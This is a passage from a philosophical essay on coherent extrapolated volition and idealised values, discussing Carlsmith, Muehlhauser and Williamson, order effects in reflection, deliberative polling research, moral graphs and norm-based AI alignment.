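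David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise people's wishes. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he points out that people keep a watch's batteries charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. By the same reasoning, if a person's wishes *make* things good for her, it is unclear why they need improving first.

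Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that CEV is a method of finding out what people value, not a theory of what makes things good, and that it can make mistakes as long as the result is a good place to live. This greatly weakens Sobel's objections because, as *Against utilitarianism* points out, his argument assumes that the adviser must never err. But the method can only find out what someone values if there is already a fact about it. The dieter clearly prefers cold cola to warm. If she had to choose between becoming a monk and a soldier, though, there might be no fact about which she values more until she had become one of them.

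### Which reflection, and in what order?

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people have conflicting attitudes, so reflection has to produce their goals, and different kinds of reflection may produce different goals. If the goals were already written in people's brains, we could read them directly and wouldn't need to idealise people's values.

Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. It says this is something like happiness but that it can't explain further. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. He can't tell whether the other version has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he isn't sure there is an answer.

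A person's own opinions about how to reflect don't determine which method we should use to extrapolate her values. Those opinions may conflict, or she may be mistaken about them. Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, and she would approve of almost any method once she had been through it. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but she would call it insight afterwards.

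The order of reflection can matter even when its content is fixed. Suppose the dieter gives health a weight of w and pleasure a weight of 1 − w. A can brings her 6 units of pleasure and costs 8 units of health:

worth of a can = 6(1 − w) − 8w = 6 − 14w

At first w is 0.5, so a can is worth −1. Two experiences could change her. Nursing an aunt with diabetes would move w halfway to 1, and reading a great cook's memoir would move it halfway to 0. But an experience changes her only if it isn't too far from what she already believes. If w is above 0.6, the memoir seems shallow to her, and if w is below 0.4, she thinks her aunt was just unlucky.

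| Order | w at first | After one experience | After both | Worth of a can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt, then memoir | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −4.5 |
| Memoir, then aunt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

She has the same experiences and learns the same facts in either order, but she refuses the can in one case and buys it in the other. Repeating the experiences makes no difference, and each version of her would say the other had missed the point. If she were always open to both, the order would still matter, but in the opposite direction, because the later experience would count for more. Nursing her aunt first would leave w at 0.375 and the can worth 0.75, while reading the memoir first would leave w at 0.625 and the can worth −2.75.

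The model leaves out reflective people's ability to question how they reached a conclusion. If the dieter learned that a different order would have changed her mind, she might trust her conclusion less and reconsider it. Whether real people do this is an empirical question.

### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson, drawing on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions would join a parliament where they could vote and make trades. This gives the versions a way to reach a decision, and no one has to live several lives and forget them.

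The parliament's decision depends on who its members are. Suppose, as a crude stand-in for votes and trades, that the dieter's parliament averages its members' valuations. If half the members nursed the aunt first and half read the memoir first, the can is worth −1 and she should leave it. If three quarters read the memoir first, it is worth 0.75 and she should buy it. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise the problem. In their example, a person would go insane in most of her possible lives, so members chosen at random would produce "a vote by the mad". They also admit that no member would have lived every life it was voting on, and that very detailed simulations might be people with moral claims. A reader of the essay asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as a final solution to conflicts between people.

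*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* doesn't claim that a parliament answers the worry about advisers who think people would be better off dead. A comment under it, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests that such advisers are showing loss aversion, because they see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with their own. People already form circular preferences when they judge gains and losses from their own position, so any extrapolation would have to replace these judgements with consistent ones about outcomes. The adviser could then recognise an improvement to an ordinary life as a gain.

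In the same comment, the commenter imagines becoming addicted to heroin and thinking it an excellent idea. He does not want this counted as a reason to give him heroin. He wants to judge the addict's experience by his current values instead of adopting the addict's desires. That would rule out wireheading for anyone who now objects to it. But people's present attitudes would also limit how far reflection could change their values, and some of those attitudes might be mistakes of the kind that CEV was supposed to correct.

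In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answers the complaint that nobody could ever compute CEV by saying that a machine could make an informed guess, as people can. He thinks humanity's CEV is much more likely to favour rich and happy lives than to have everyone sit in a dark room in pain. This is a good answer for easy cases. Carlsmith accepts something similar, since he doubts that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A machine could therefore act only on what nearly all the versions agree about, much as Bernheim and Rangel rely only on choices that never reverse. For example, both versions of the dieter would prefer cold cola to warm.

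Another way to avoid problems is to take small steps. People could first get more time, safety and information, and then decide for themselves which further improvements to trust. At every stage they would defer to somebody they could still understand. However, the early steps could determine where the later ones lead, as the order of the dieter's experiences did.

Carlsmith concludes that possible selves are advisers, and that a person has to decide how much to listen to each. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, so there is no complete answer to discover in advance. A person can manage without one, but someone programming a machine to act on people's values still needs a rule for which advisers it should listen to.

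### Small differences between people

Even if each person's reflection had a single outcome, different people might reach different outcomes. Yudkowsky argues that a future missing one human value could be worthless. For instance, a powerful machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith observes that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, think such a future would be fine. If slightly wrong values ruin everything under extreme optimisation, other people's values might do so too.

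Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They might give to the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, and each might see the other's universe as a waste.

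Carlsmith calls the idea that such people would come to agree after enough reflection "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also notes that pessimists about AI expect a machine with messy, conflicting goals to end up with strange ones after it reflects and makes them consistent. People have messy, conflicting goals too, so the pessimists would need to explain why human reflection is safer.

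Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that nearly everyone's ideal future would be a disaster to everyone else. He also thinks the argument about small differences may be exaggerated, for AI systems as well as for people. CEV also offers some protection against the problem if it keeps its rules about coherence. If utilitarians disagreed about what to do with the universe, it would not impose either plan. But it might then do very little, and people would still have to settle their differences by other means.

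### How real people reflect

Nobody can run CEV, but researchers have studied what happens when people think about moral and political questions for somewhat longer than usual.

Professional philosophers should be good subjects for testing whether reflection makes moral judgements more stable, since reflection is part of their job. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that philosophers' judgements about pairs of moral dilemmas depended on which dilemma they read first. The order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issues in question, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less susceptible than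 the rest.

This is a problem for anyone who expects reflection to correct for the order in which people consider questions. But the delay was short, and people feel strongly pulled both ways in these dilemmas. The results don't suggest that a philosopher would change her mind about slavery because of the order of the questions.

Deliberative polls give people more time and better information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, spends about a weekend in moderated discussions and sessions with experts, and then answers the survey again. Opinions often change substantially. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 poll of about 500 voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

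Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation in these polls also led more people to rank the options as if they all lay on one shared scale, such as from most to least public spending. The effect was strongest for less familiar issues. People who agree on the scale can still disagree about which point on it is best, but majority votes among them don't form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

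The result also depends on who people talk to. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Within each group, people agreed more than before. Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up further together doesn't specify who talks to whom, so a machine would have to decide. Somebody also had to choose the mixed groups, balanced briefings and moderators for the deliberative polls.

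Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, tried to measure directly whether people agree about which values are better. Two people who say they value honesty may mean different things. One may attend to whether she can fully endorse her words, and the other to whether somebody might read too much into them. So they described each value by what a person pays attention to when using it to make a choice. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another, in a particular situation, would have become wiser.

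When people broadly agree that one value is wiser than another, their judgement becomes an arrow pointing to the wiser value. Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting network a *moral graph*. An algorithm like Google's original one for ranking web pages then finds the values that rank as wisest for each situation, giving more weight to arrows from values that themselves rank highly. This lets someone's values develop without averaging them with everyone else's.

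They tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using deliberately divisive questions such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Nearly nine in ten participants said the process represented them well, and about as many thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest.

That is more agreement than one might expect on abortion, but the question was how a chatbot should talk to someone about it, which is easier to agree on than abortion itself. A language model also helped participants put their values into words, and it may have made those values sound more alike or more reasonable than they were. Participants judged imagined changes, so the graph records what people now consider wise rather than what they would think after making the change. The graph looks promising as a guide to short-distance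 extrapolation, but it has no obvious way to reach anything that would take years of education to appreciate.

### Norms instead of preferences

If extrapolation is reliable only at short distances, one response is to stop looking for a complete account of what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue against treating human values as preferences for a machine to satisfy. They think preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that it may be impossible to measure some values on a common scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise anything. They would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

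Human professionals already work this way. A dietitian may remind the dieter of her resolution. A shopkeeper normally shouldn't, but he shouldn't lie to her about the sugar either. Neither needs to know what she would want after a thousand years of reflection. A norm could forbid an AI system from changing her tastes without her knowledge, a fault her ratings would never reveal. People who disagree about the purpose of life can still agree on what a tax adviser may do with their records. Different systems could follow different norms, so no single set of values would have to govern them all.

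Yudkowsky objected to targets of this kind in 2004. If human psychology contains 245 drives and a programmer writes rules that capture the first ten, a powerful machine that follows those rules will disregard the other 235, and might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that their systems would have limited roles, so people would still look after whatever the norms omitted. That answer is good for a tax adviser but much weaker for a system that ran an economy, which has no precedent in any human role.

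Existing norms can also be unjust. A household assistant that followed the norms of 1800 would have returned escaped slaves. Requiring everyone affected to agree would exclude such norms, since the slaves would have refused. But billions of people can't negotiate with one another, so someone would have to estimate what they would agree to if they were informed, reasonable and free from threats. That again means asking what idealised people would want, but about something narrower than the whole future. People may find it easier to say whether an assistant should secretly try to change their tastes than to say what they would want if they knew everything.
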